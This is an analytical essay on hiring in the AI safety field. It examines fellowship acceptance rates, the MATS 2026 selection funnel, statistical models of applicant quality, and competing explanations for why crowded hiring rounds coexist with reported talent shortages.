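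A hiring manager from outside the field suggested comparing the scores that different people gave the same application. This is easier and needs no follow-up. If two markers' scores correlate at 0.5 and their errors are independent, neither marker's scores can correlate with performance above 0.71, however performance is measured. In one technical round this manager had run, the panel members turned out to have different ideas of what a strong candidate looked like, which was not apparent from the final scores.

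## How many applicants are serious contenders

If performance follows a normal distribution, the best of 1,000 applicants leads the second best by 0.29 SD on average, but only if all 1,000 are serious contenders. In AI safety, many applicants lack the skills for the role, and many of the good ones apply to several programmes and can join only one. An employer's effective pool is therefore smaller than its number of applications, sometimes far smaller.

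### Reported volumes

Fellowships publish more figures than employers do. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts applications for five rounds, and Ryan Kidd of MATS has given acceptance rates for two. Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* estimates a 3.5% acceptance rate for its nine-week research fellowship in London, while Pivotal's announcement for summer 2026 puts the rate at around 3%. SPAR's *Advice for applying* breaks down the chance of acceptance to its part-time remote programme by how many individual mentors' projects a person applied to. The oldest count is from ERA, which took 31 of 631 applicants in 2023.

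| Fellowship | Round | Applications | Acceptance rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATS | Summer 2022 | Not given | 33% |
| MATS | Summer 2024 | 1,184 completed | Not given |
| MATS | Winter 2024–25 | 878 completed | Not given |
| MATS | Summer 2025 | 1,454 completed | 4.3% of first-stage applicants, about 7% of those who completed every stage |
| MATS | Winter 2026 | 1,296 completed | Not given |
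| MATS | Summer 2026 | 2,210 completed | 5.7% received an offer |
| Pivotal | Summer 2026 | Not given | Typically around 3% |
| SPAR | Fall 2025 | 5 to 249 per project, no total | 13% with 1–2 projects, 20% with 3–5, 33% with 6–10 |
| ERA | Summer 2023 | 631 | 4.9% |

The two summer 2025 rates describe the same group of fellows. Since 1,454 people completed every stage, the lower rate implies that roughly 2,400 started. The summer 2026 count includes 212 people who failed the first screen, so it may be more comparable to the 2,400 than to the 1,454. If so, the apparent 52% growth between the two summers is largely due to a change in what MATS counted.

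No application totals appear to be public for Anthropic's fellows programme, LASR Labs, GovAI's seasonal fellowships or Astra, a fellowship run by the Berkeley research centre Constellation. GovAI's job advertisement mentioned 15,000 applications, but that may have been a hypothetical example. An applicant to SPAR put its overall acceptance rate in fall 2025 at about 18%, and Kidd said it had accepted about 300 people in its latest round. Those second-hand figures suggest around 1,700 applicants.

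Counts for staff jobs are even scarcer. The clearest comes from Ball, who reported more than 1,200 applications for one opening at Open Philanthropy. Someone replying to her was sure that over 800 of them had no chance, because people use tools that fill in forms automatically, but offered no data. An Open Philanthropy staff member also doubted that the organization's pool was very deep. They expected its technical AI safety jobs to draw many fewer applicants than similar jobs at AI companies, partly because the companies pay more.

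Some government hiring bypasses the open applicant pool. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes an exception to the usual open-competition rules for the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute's parent department argued that it needed highly specialised technical skills that government lacked. The Commission then let the institute recruit a small number of people for defined types of role, after several technical and behavioural interviews. The department had to stress how scarce these skills were to get the exception, and no applicant count for the institute appears to be public.

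Fellowship figures are a poor guide to AI safety jobs, because a recent graduate can be a serious contender for MATS and have no chance at most of these jobs. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* classes 6% of the public openings at eight AI safety organisations as accessible to people early in their careers. Another 46% have explicitly senior titles.

### The summer 2026 MATS funnel

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the fullest account of how a large pool shrinks. It starts with 2,203 people, excluding duplicates. A language model screened their first forms and removed the 212 who clearly fell short of a minimum standard. The model then graded the remaining 1,991 on research, technical and soft skills, and 804 of them went on to mentor review.

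This second cut removed 1,187 people, more than any other. The research streams then reviewed their own applicants and invited 519 to a work test or an interview. At the end, 189 people appeared on at least one stream's ranked list. Of these, 126 received offers and 63 joined the waitlist.

The accompanying text reports that streams ranked about 30% of the people who reached mentor review, but 189 out of 804 is 23.5%. MATS's *Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* reports that 1,059 people applied to at least one stream, and 189 would be 18% of that larger group.

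The number of serious contenders depends on where one draws the line. The 1,991 who passed the first screen are too many, since that screen removed only the clearly unsuitable. The 519 are applicants whom at least one stream considered worth a closer look, although mentors' time also limited how many they could invite. The 189 are almost certainly too few.

#### Why an unranked applicant may be capable

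Mentors ranked 189 applicants for about 120 MATS places, or about 1.6 per place. A mentor with one place has little reason to rank twenty acceptable people, so the lists might not have been longer even if twice as many capable people had applied.

MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* shows that streams in the empirical research track invited 71% of the highest-scoring tenth of finalists to a work test or interview, but ranked only 38%. These scores are weak predictors of performance, so some of the other 62% were probably less able than their scores suggested, though it would be surprising if nearly all of them were.

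People who applied to more streams were also more likely to be ranked. Streams ranked 5.5% of those who applied to one or two, and 29.5% of those who applied to between 16 and 20. MATS attributes most of this to strong applicants applying more widely, and says that the central score matters more than the number of streams when a model includes both. But the model's standardised coefficient is larger for the number of streams (0.28) than for the score (0.19), so some applicants may have gone unranked because they applied to too few streams.

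SPAR tells rejected applicants that mentors often have more strong candidates than places, and that a brilliant person can be turned down because the project needs a different skill. SPAR has an obvious reason to be encouraging, but ERA's experience in 2023 was similar. ERA was impressed by its applications and took more people than it had planned.

Returning applicants provide better evidence. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that streams ranked 15.2% of the 567 people who had applied to an earlier cohort, compared with 6.2% of first-timers. Returning applicants made up 86 (46%) of the 188 ranked people whose application history MATS knew. MATS doesn't know how their earlier applications ended, but most were presumably unsuccessful. Some will have improved since, and those who thought they had no chance probably didn't reapply. Even so, a large share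 of the people mentors wanted in 2026 had probably been rejected in an earlier year.

### The effective pool

A commenter replying to Pivotal suspected that a fairly small group of applicants each have a very good chance while most have almost none. If 100 of 1,000 applicants each had a 30% chance and the other 900 each had a 0.5% chance, about 35 would get in. The acceptance rate would be 3.5%, but no applicant would have a chance close to that.

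AI-written applications make it harder to tell who belongs in which group. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, flagged at least one answer from 37% of the 2,104 applicants with enough text to check. Flags were most common in answers on technical governance, at about 51%, and least common in writing samples, at 7% to 12%.

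On the most-answered question, streams ranked 5.1% of applicants whose answer Pangram flagged as AI-written and 9.7% of those whose answer looked human. About 22 of the 430 flagged applicants still made it onto a list, and an employer that threw out every flagged application would have lost them. Pangram can also be wrong, for instance about a non-native English speaker who used AI only to edit. The data don't show whether reviewers marked down AI-written text or whether the applicants who used AI were weaker.

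Other applicants can do the job but go elsewhere. MATS made 126 offers and 108 people accepted one, so at least 18 of the first offers were not accepted, and more if some of the 108 came off the waitlist. For example, one applicant's diary of the 2025–26 season describes applying to seven programmes, each of which counted them as an applicant. The applications took about 60 hours, and the applicant also took part in SPAR. They then had offers from Astra and ERA, chose Astra, and withdrew before a final interview at LASR Labs.

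The diary may describe an unusually successful applicant, but applying widely often takes little extra work. Astra accepted the same coding score and references as MATS. Constellation also handles applications for Anthropic's fellows programme, so it may know how far the two pools overlap, but no programme appears to have published such a figure. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* looked at 647 current and past fellows of nine programmes and found that 21.5% had done another fellowship. That figure counts only people who got into two programmes and listed them on LinkedIn. The overlap among applicants is probably much larger, since applying to a second programme takes hours and completing one takes months.

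### Ten employers and 1,500 people

Suppose ten employers each have one post and each receive 1,000 applications. If all 10,000 applications come from the same 1,500 people, each person has applied to six or seven employers on average, and there are 150 people per post instead of 1,000. Adding up the employers' figures would therefore overstate the number of applicants.

Suppose also that people choose at random where to apply, and that all ten employers want the same qualities and measure them perfectly. The best of the 1,500 applies to about two thirds of the employers and is the first choice at each. The second-best is the first choice at about two of the others. On average, the ten first offers go to about three people, who can accept only one each, so about seven employers lose their first choice.

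Those seven then turn to their second choices, who also overlap. By the time the last employer fills its post, the ten best people usually have jobs, so it hires roughly the eleventh best. If quality follows a normal distribution, that person is about 2.5 SD above average. From its own 1,000 applications, this employer could expect a first choice at 3.24 SD and a second choice at 2.95. Its hire is nearly 0.8 SD below its first choice, more than two and a half times the expected gap between its first and second choices.

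The loss is this large because all ten employers agree about who is best. If they wanted unrelated things, most would have different favourites and get them. Real employers are somewhere in between. Noisy assessments also spread the offers out, because employers who measure the same quality badly will often pick different people.

The MATS streams drew from a shared pool of applicants. The 1,059 applicants sent about 8,900 applications, roughly eight each, and 82 of them applied to more than 20 streams. If each of the 100 or so mentors had run a separate stream, they would have received an average of nearly 90 applications each, although there were only about 11 applicants per mentor.

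Pivotal points out that someone who gets into ten fellowships can accept only one, which lowers the value of applying to any one of them. The other nine programmes have their offers declined.

### Adding weak applicants

Listing a job on a popular website may attract hundreds of people who would never have heard of it otherwise. Whether they affect the quality gap between the top candidates depends on how many are as good as the existing leaders. For example, a pool might start with 100 applicants whose quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1, and then gain 900 more.

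| The 900 extra applicants | Best applicant | Gap between first and second | Chance that the top two stay the same |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody extra applies | 2.51 | 0.36 | 100% |
| Average 2 SD lower, same spread | 2.51 | 0.36 | About 97% |
| Same distribution as the first 100 | 3.24 | 0.29 | About 1% |
| Average 1 SD lower, spread 1.5 times as wide | 3.8 | 0.43 | Under 1% |

When a pool grows tenfold but the extra applicants are much weaker, the employer has ten times as many applications to read, and the top two candidates are nearly always the same.

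The last row might describe an advertisement that attracts many beginners and some very experienced career changers. The newcomers are worse on average, but because they vary more, the best of them are better than anyone in the original pool. The gap between the top candidates also widens, even though both groups are normally distributed. An employer that sees the average application getting worse therefore can't conclude that its best candidates are getting worse or closer together in quality.

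Given these results, the claim that 800 of Open Philanthropy's 1,200 applications were hopeless matters less than it sounds. If the other 400 follow a normal distribution, the expected gap between the top two is about 0.31 SD, compared with 0.29 SD for 1,200. The headcount is seriously misleading only when there are very few serious applicants. With 20, the expected gap is 0.46 SD, and with four it is 0.73 SD.

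It is hard to tell which row MATS's growth resembles. MATS's figures show applicants becoming more formally qualified over the four cohorts from summer 2024 to winter 2026, although MATS says they have become less so. The share with a doctoral-level education rose from 20% to 28%, and the share with only a bachelor's degree fell from 44% to 35%. The percentages for summer 2026 add up to only 75%, so they aren't comparable. Qualifications are a crude measure of research ability, but these figures give no sign that a large influx of weaker applicants diluted the pool before summer 2026.

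### Whether larger pools brought better fellows

Kidd says that the standard at MATS has risen with every programme for four years, citing a falling acceptance rate and consistent improvement in mentors' ratings, coding scores and the jobs participants went on to get. Someone who hires in the field replied that the typical participant had obviously become worse over the last few cohorts, and that many could no longer explain why AI might threaten human survival.

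The two partly measure different things. Kidd agreed that more mentors now care mainly about a fellow's ability to carry out machine-learning research and less about their grasp of AI safety strategy, and he thinks this is good. A cohort could get better at running experiments while becoming less interested in why the experiments matter.

The falling acceptance rate doesn't show whether there are more serious contenders, because the rate also falls when weak people apply. If applicants in 2022 and 2025 had come from the same normal distribution, lowering the acceptance rate from 33% to 7% would raise the average fellow's selection score by about 0.8 SD. At a validity of 0.5, performance would improve by about 0.4 SD. If none of the extra applicants were good enough to be admitted, there would be no improvement. Better coding scores are also weak evidence, since they barely predicted mentors'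 ratings among the fellows MATS admitted.

The ratings themselves are in MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*. They are averages of four marks out of ten.

| Cohort | Ratings | Completed applications per rating | Mean | Share at 8 or above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summer 2024 | 95 | 12.5 | 7.20 | 22% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 76 | 11.6 | 7.34 | 33% |
| Summer 2025 | 106 | 13.7 | 7.16 | 25% |
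| Winter 2026 | 93 | 13.9 | 7.52 | 40% |

MATS calls these results remarkably stable and puts the share of high ratings at 25% to 35%, though the shares in the table range from 22% to 40%. With this many ratings, a rise from 22% to 40% is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the rating forms and mentors changed between cohorts, so the winter 2026 cohort may have been rated more generously. Kidd made his statement before that cohort began. Over the three cohorts before it, the average rose and then fell below where it started, so it didn't increase consistently. He may have been relying on the years before summer 2024, which the table leaves out.

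Fellows from the largest of the four pools, summer 2025, had the lowest average rating. This is weak evidence about whether growth helps, because MATS added places as applications grew, and the number of completed applications per rated fellow varied only between about 12 and 14. Even if the extra applicants were as good as the earlier ones, a change that small would raise average performance by about 0.04 SD, far too little to detect with 100 ratings. A better test would need ratings from the summer 2022 cohort, when MATS accepted a third of applicants, or from the summer 2026 cohort, whose fellows had no ratings when MATS did the analysis.

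Someone who took part in both the fourth and eighth cohorts guessed that quality had gone down slightly. They remembered more people in the fourth who had impressed them, and more who were very weak. Another commenter offered a similar theory, which was mostly speculation, that early participants were a little worse on average but varied more, so the early cohorts produced more outstanding people. One person's memory of two cohorts is weak evidence for this, but we can't rule it out from average ratings, which could rise even if the best fellows became less exceptional.

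Pivotal has the opposite impression of its own fellowship, which grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. A member of its team guessed that acceptance rates across AI safety programmes had stayed about the same for two years because places had grown along with interest. They thought the best fellows had probably become more exceptional, while the last person admitted was about as good as before.

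We would expect this if the new applicants resemble the old ones. At a constant acceptance rate of 3.5%, 15 places correspond to about 430 applicants and 38 places to about 1,090. If quality follows the same normal distribution in both years, the last person admitted is about 1.8 SD above average each time. The best applicant is about 0.28 SD better in the larger pool, but the expected lead over the second best is still about 0.3 SD.

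## Why crowded hiring rounds and talent shortages coexist

An employer can reject 999 of 1,000 applicants and still be short of people if it hires only those above a certain standard. Suppose applicant quality is normally distributed and the hiring bar is 3 standard deviations above the average. Each applicant has a 0.00135 chance of clearing the bar, so about 1.35 people do in an average round. The chance that nobody clears it is (1 − 0.00135)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 26%. The chance that exactly one person does is 1,000 × 0.00135 × (1 − 0.00135)⁹⁹⁹, or 35%.

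| Hiring bar, in SDs above average | Average number who clear it | Nobody clears it | Exactly one does | Two or more do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 22.8 | Almost never | Almost never | Almost always |
| 2.5 | 6.2 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 98.6% |
| 3 | 1.35 | 26% | 35% | 39% |
| 3.5 | 0.23 | 79% | 18% | 2% |

With the bar at 2 SD, the employer has about 23 acceptable people to choose from. With the bar at 3 SD, in nearly half of the rounds where the employer finds anyone acceptable, there is only one such person, and the post stays empty if that person declines. Two employers with identical pools but different bars could therefore both be right while disagreeing about whether good people are scarce.

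A high bar also gives an employer a reason to want many applicants. Going from 1,000 applicants to 2,000 cuts the share of failed rounds from 26% to 7%, even though the employer will reject nearly all of the additional applicants.

The harm from losing the only acceptable candidate depends on why the bar is where it is. If the bar marks the point where hiring someone is no better than hiring nobody, the employer loses only the candidate's lead over the bar, which averages 0.28 SD. That is about the same as the usual gap between first and second in a pool of 1,000. The runner-up in these rounds is 0.43 SD behind the top candidate on average, but hiring them would be worse than leaving the post empty.

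The loss is larger if the employer sets a higher bar and turns down people who would do useful work. This can make sense when someone better may apply next month, or when a bad hire is hard to dismiss. Leaders in the Rethink Priorities survey put the average loss from an empty post at about three times the loss from hiring their second choice, so they seem to have been thinking of runners-up who were well worth hiring.

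### Too few people to supervise

Interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 suggest one reason employers set a high bar. According to MATS, technical organisations lack senior people who can supervise juniors. A senior researcher can mentor only a few people well, and an organisation that grows too fast may overwhelm its existing staff. More funding doesn't remove this limit, so employers become extremely selective and look for people who can set their own research direction and contribute straight away.

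Some larger organisations, by contrast, had the capacity to take on more people, but internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring. A strong candidate could miss out at one of these organisations because no post existed.

Interviewees also said AI is raising hiring standards. Juniors often accept badly designed AI-written code that senior engineers could spot and correct, and someone has to rewrite it later. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. For now they mostly wanted people who could run experiments quickly within an existing line of research, but most of the technical organisations expected people who start new ones to become more valuable within two years.

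MATS describes the report as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. It chose the organisations using its own knowledge of the field, one person conducted all the interviews and wrote the report, and few of the interviews covered governance. MATS also has a stake in the findings, since it trains the kind of people these employers hire and uses the report to ask for donations. But the finding that there are too few places for juniors is somewhat more credible because it is awkward for an organisation that trains many of them. The forecasts deserve less trust. When a reader asked how well a similar MATS report from 2024 had held up, the person who replied gave a general impression and said nobody had expressly assessed it.

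A shortage of supervisors can lead an employer to reject people it would be glad to have. Suppose 23 applicants clear a bar set 2 SD above the mean, but the senior staff can supervise only 12. The employer then rejects 11 people who are good enough. The last person hired is about 0.03 SD better than the first person rejected, a difference no interview could detect.

Scarce supervision can also raise the hiring bar. Suppose a junior researcher's work is worth $120,000 a year more than their salary, but they need five hours of a senior colleague's time in each of 46 weeks. If that time is worth $200 an hour, the supervision costs $46,000 and the hire is worthwhile. If it is worth $600 an hour, the supervision costs $138,000 and the hire is not worthwhile. At the higher rate, an equally productive junior who needs only two hours a week would still be worth hiring, and would bring the organisation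 $82,800 a year more than the first. So a shortage of supervisors can create a wide gap in value to an employer between two people who do equally good work, if one of them is much more independent.

### Six explanations and their predictions

Scarce supervision is one of at least six explanations for why employers with hundreds of applicants say they can't find people. Several could be true at once, but they predict different things.

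| Explanation | Unfilled posts | Pay | Repeat searches | Runners-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Many juniors, few seniors | Senior posts stay open and junior ones fill | Rises for seniors | Common for senior posts | Seniors soon find work, juniors struggle |
| Too few supervisors | Few junior vacancies, because employers create few junior posts | Rises for people who can supervise | Rare for junior posts | Many capable juniors have no job in the field |
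| Costly, unreliable vetting | Posts stay open although able people applied | Little reason to rise | Common, sometimes ending in the hire of someone rejected earlier | Many would do well if hired |
| Employers chase the same few people | Posts stay open after refusals | Rises as employers outbid each other | Common after a refusal | Another employer soon hires them |
| Small improvements are worth a lot | Few, since the second choice is acceptable | High for first choices | Long searches more than repeated ones | They get the job if the first choice declines |
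| Loose or self-serving use of "talent-constrained" | No more than in other fields | Flat | Rare | Capable people stay out of work |

#### Many juniors, few experienced people

In April 2026, Constellation and Kairos, which runs SPAR and other training programmes, argued that the hardest jobs to fill in AI safety were outside research. They drew on their own hiring and on conversations with about 30 senior leaders. In their experience, a research post often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a post for a programme manager, chief of staff or similar generalist often attracts five or fewer, despite hundreds of applications.

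Those numbers are consistent with a hiring standard that very few applicants meet. If an average of two qualified people apply per round, and the number varies by chance, about 14% of rounds will have no qualified applicants and 27% will have exactly one. An employer that averages dozens of qualified applicants will almost never get so few.

Qualified applicants can be rare without being exceptional at any one thing, because they have to meet several requirements at once. Kairos and Constellation wanted people who were committed to the mission, understood AI safety and were generally competent. If one applicant in five meets each requirement, and the requirements are independent, only one in 125 meets all three, or about two in 300.

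Fellowships are also concentrated in research. Kairos and Constellation counted more than 20 research fellowships, with 2,000 to 2,500 fellows expected in 2026, and about seven fellowships for other work, with around 300 fellows. They published these figures while announcing a new residency for generalists, so they had a reason to stress the need for one.

Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes how organisations hiring for senior operations posts choose between committed juniors and experienced people who lack that commitment. She found no solid evidence of a founder shortage, and only anecdotes about a leader shortage. A leader shortage could be hard to see, because a researcher may take over an organisation out of duty, so the post never appears as a vacancy.

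#### Costly and unreliable vetting

An employer may have plenty of suitable applicants and still be unable to identify them. Suppose it will hire anyone it expects to perform at least 1.5 SD above average. About 67 of 1,000 applicants are that good. But if the employer's tests have a validity of 0.5, a candidate must score 3 SD above average to have an expected performance of 1.5 SD, and on average only 1.35 of the 1,000 will. Raising the validity to 0.6 lowers the necessary score to 2.5 SD, which about six applicants will reach on average.

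This kind of shortage disappears as hiring tests improve, even if nobody new applies. This helps explain why employers value references from people they trust.

Hiring errors may also keep out the experienced people whom employers say they want. A commenter on *80,000 Hours says we need more people* (Nick, 2026) said that employers give too much weight to experience within effective altruism, so candidates with two years in such jobs can beat people who have had far more responsibility elsewhere. The commenter based this on conversations with mid-career professionals, who see only their own side of a rejection.

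#### Employers chasing the same people, or small improvements

Because applicant pools overlap, many employers are likely to want the same few people, and most will then lose their first choice. Those employers still need someone, so the runners-up should find work quickly. Many strong candidates instead report slow job searches, but they may not be the people employers are competing over.

An employer may also search hard because a small improvement in the person it hires is worth a lot to it. If applicant quality is normally distributed and perfectly measured, the best of 1,000 applicants is on average 0.73 standard deviations (SD) better than the best of 100. This contradicts one commenter in the discussion with Nick, who thought the best applicant would be about as good if only a tenth as many people applied for these jobs. If the employer's assessments have a validity of 0.5, meaning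 they correlate 0.5 with job performance, the smaller pool lowers the expected quality of the hire by about 0.37 SD. That is a loss of roughly $15,000 a year in a junior post where one SD is worth $40,000.

But if each of the 900 extra applicants spends an hour on the form, producing that $15,000 takes 900 hours of their time. The employer gets the gain while the applicants put in most of the time, so rounds can stay crowded even when the crowding is wasteful. Another commenter supported closing applications after a fixed number, such as 70.

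#### Loose talk

The claim that a field is "talent-constrained" is hard to disprove because the term can mean so many things. A reader whose feedback appears in *An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, another page by agent18, asked whether it meant that few applicants with PhDs get rejected. The reader also objected to supporting the same claim with surveys in one place and rejection rates in another. Rejection rates can't settle whether a field is talent-constrained, because a high hiring bar produces both a shortage and many rejections.

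A commenter on *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* suggested why people might keep calling effective altruism talent-constrained after that stopped being accurate, though it may have been true in the movement's early days. The commenter argued that competitive hiring makes an organisation look prestigious, that people who got through a gruelling process need to believe their jobs do an exceptional amount of good, and that few employers publish figures that would correct anyone. The commenter thought technical AI safety might really be talent-constrained.

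Self-interest is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because employers outside any such movement make the same complaint. The Pragmatic Engineer, a software industry newsletter, interviewed 30 technology hiring managers and three recruiters in 2025. A single post could attract more than 1,000 applicants, yet managers struggled to find top candidates, and many companies hired mostly through referrals and direct approaches. A later article in the newsletter described experienced engineers who got few replies to their applications while managers struggled to find experienced engineers. Poor matching and unreliable vetting would explain this better than careless claims by people promoting a cause.

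### What vacancies and pay show so far

Some of the best evidence on repeat searches comes from animal advocacy. Someone from a careers organisation in that field told Ball that it had advertised 3,000 jobs between 2021 and 2024. Employers had reposted 18% of about 380 high-impact roles, compared with 2.5% of the others. The difference suggests real scarcity in some jobs, but some of it comes from how the organisation defined "high-impact", which depended partly on whether a role needed skills already known to be in short supply. Employers also didn't repost most of the high-impact roles.

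Zurek reports, from her own research that was then unpublished, that many technical AI safety research fellowships and at least a few governance fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. Many of the technical fellowships do so despite acceptance rates below 3%. If the programmes had mentors to spare, a lack of supervision can't explain the empty places. The cause could be a very high bar, or selectors failing to recognise people above it.

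Some employers have also grown faster than the supervision explanation would suggest. Kairos (2026) grew from three staff in January to 12 later that year, while advertising ten more posts and aiming for 18 people by December. Longview Philanthropy, a foundation, grew from four grantmakers to ten in a year, according to Zurek, who guessed that foundations might lose quality if they grew any faster. A commenter warned Kairos about growing too quickly and advised it to be ready to fire people afterwards. It is too early to know whether that warning was justified.

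Pay should rise if employers are competing for scarce people. Kairos offered base salaries of $140,000 to $195,000 for senior posts and $105,000 to $145,000 for generalists, with more in expensive cities. The midpoint for senior posts is about a third higher than for generalists, which could reflect a moderate shortage of senior people or just the ordinary premium for experience. One employer's salaries also can't show whether pay is rising. Charities may keep pay down for reasons unrelated to supply, such as what their funders will accept.

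Figures from Greenhouse, a hiring software company, suggest that employers aren't actively trying to fill 18 to 22% of the jobs posted in a typical quarter (Axios, 2026). Some keep advertisements open to build a pool of candidates for future jobs, and others change their plans. An AI safety job that has been open for months may therefore mean that the employer couldn't find a suitable candidate, or that it has hardly been looking.

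### The 2025 debate

Ball wanted employers to stop implying that people were scarce. She knew a woman who had worked for eight years at a leading effective altruism organisation and was now competing with newcomers for her next job. Someone with three doctorates replied that they had applied for almost 50 jobs at 30 organisations in two years and got none of them. Ball proposed that employers start with people they already knew of, such as candidates who had narrowly missed out in earlier rounds. She suggested this might fill 80% of roles faster with decent candidates.

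A hiring manager answered that a list of strong people still needs sorting for each new job, because someone who does well in one role may not suit another. The manager also warned that personal networks favour people who resemble their existing members, though Ball replied that she had meant professional networks. A staff member at 80,000 Hours added that underconfident people often rule themselves out, so an advertisement that discouraged unlikely candidates might deter some of the best.

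The two sides were partly talking about different jobs. Ball was thinking of communications, fundraising and similar work, which she thought most applicants could do well enough. Someone who hires researchers said there were tens or hundreds of people they would gladly hire as researchers, but that it was much harder to find anyone who could develop a strategy for a research area and carry it out independently. That employer could easily replace a researcher who declined an offer, but would struggle to replace a strategy lead.

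They also disagreed about the cost of mistakes. The person from the animal advocacy careers organisation said that a bad hire can cost three to five times as much as a hiring round. Ball replied that hiring through networks would still be cheaper unless 15 to 20% of those hires were disasters. If each network hire saves the cost of one round, the other person's figures put the threshold a little higher, at 20 to 33% extra bad hires. Neither had data on how often that happens. The calculation also treats every hire as either a disaster or fine, so it leaves out the gap between a good hire and a slightly better one.

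By the end they agreed on more than their opening positions suggested. The careers organisation's representative accepted that animal advocacy had too few high-impact jobs for all its talented people, but still said that particular skills were missing.

### Experienced people trying to get in

Nick restarted the argument in February 2026 by asking why organisations with money and excellent applicants didn't create more jobs. The manager of 80,000 Hours' job board replied that people with great credentials often lack the specific skills or field knowledge a job requires. He added that a cause can need more people even when its organisations can't yet manage them.

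In *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, Nick answered that employers can insist on a perfect fit because they have so many applicants. Technology companies that urgently needed staff during the pandemic expanded fast and trained people who weren't quite ready, and he expected a field that believed it had five to ten years to do the same. He asked why more money didn't go into managers and training if management was the bottleneck.

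The pandemic comparison is weaker than it looks, since a company with tens of thousands of staff can absorb a bad hire more easily than a charity with ten. His question about management is harder to dismiss. If supervision is scarce, creating more of it should be one of the best uses of money in the field. Kairos has since begun to do this and plans to hire research managers to support SPAR's newer mentors.

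In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026), a freelance web designer, describes trying to enter the field. She spent about six months redesigning websites for two AI safety organisations as a volunteer, taking courses and following advice from careers services. People kept telling her that the field needed her skills, but by June she had promising leads and no paid work in it.

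One reader replied that people should stop calling the field "bottlenecked on generalists" and say "highly skilled generalists" instead, because nobody would have to work unpaid for months if demand for generalists were that high. Ben West, who was trying to hire such people, asked how a job advertisement could say this without misleading anyone. "Senior" suggests years of experience more than ability, and asking for people who have already done the same work excludes those who could learn it. Asking applicants whether they are highly skilled mostly tests their confidence. If he relied on referrals, he would never hire anyone outside his own circle.

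Another reader, with more than 20 years in communications, had also heard that the field needed people like her but had not seen the shortage herself. A third suspected that the system selects people who can afford a long period of uncertainty. One of her career mentors was leaving the field because the mentor needed an income. If many others do the same, fewer experienced people will apply than were originally interested, and the field will have caused part of its shortage of senior people.

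Other interviews in 2026 covered 18 experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety and seven people on the hiring side. One professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Another said that the most effective hiring processes at big technology companies made an immediate offer to the first candidate who met every requirement. Seven of the 18 could no longer justify the effort. Most of the professionals joined the interviews through an earlier article on the same subject, so people with bad experiences may have been especially likely to come forward.

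Employers in those interviews also disagreed with each other. One regularly found at least 20 candidates in a round who seemed ready to advance. Another had trouble identifying good candidates from their CVs, because people with impressive operations backgrounds did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled.

### Which shortages make the first choice hard to replace

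When few applicants are qualified, the gap between the top two can be wide, depending on why so few qualify. If two people both clear a bar 3 SD above average on a single scale of quality, they usually differ by only a little over a quarter of an SD, because most people who clear such a high bar are only just above it. If they are the only two applicants who meet a list of requirements, such as commitment and knowledge of the field, they may differ in ability as much as any two people do, in which case the better one leads by 1.13 SD on average. Even if qualified people vary only half as much as the whole pool, the lead is about twice the 0.29 SD expected between the top two of 1,000 contenders. Senior operations and strategy posts are the most likely to have few applicants who meet all the requirements.

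Most of the other explanations don't require a large quality gap between candidates. An organisation that has run out of supervisors or authorised posts can reject many people who are nearly as good as the ones it hired. An employer that struggles to vet candidates might leave a post empty even when the pool includes able people. In the example with a validity of 0.5, the employer's top two candidates would be only about 0.15 SD apart in expected performance.

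An organisation can end up hiring someone well below its first choice, even when its top candidates are close in quality, because it may lose several of them to other employers. When small improvements are worth a lot, hiring a runner-up who is 95% as good can still cost the employer a great deal of money. That would justify a long search even though the runner-up could do the job.

We can't tell from published figures how much each explanation contributes. The evaluation specialist who audited the training programmes suggested collecting data on how long vacancies last, how often employers readvertise, and how many people apply per hire for each type of role. The specialist also suggested asking hiring managers, when they hire someone, who the other finalists were and what they would have done if this person had never applied. The answers would help distinguish employers that would have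 hired the runner-up the same week from those that would have restarted their search, since the two groups have different kinds of shortage.
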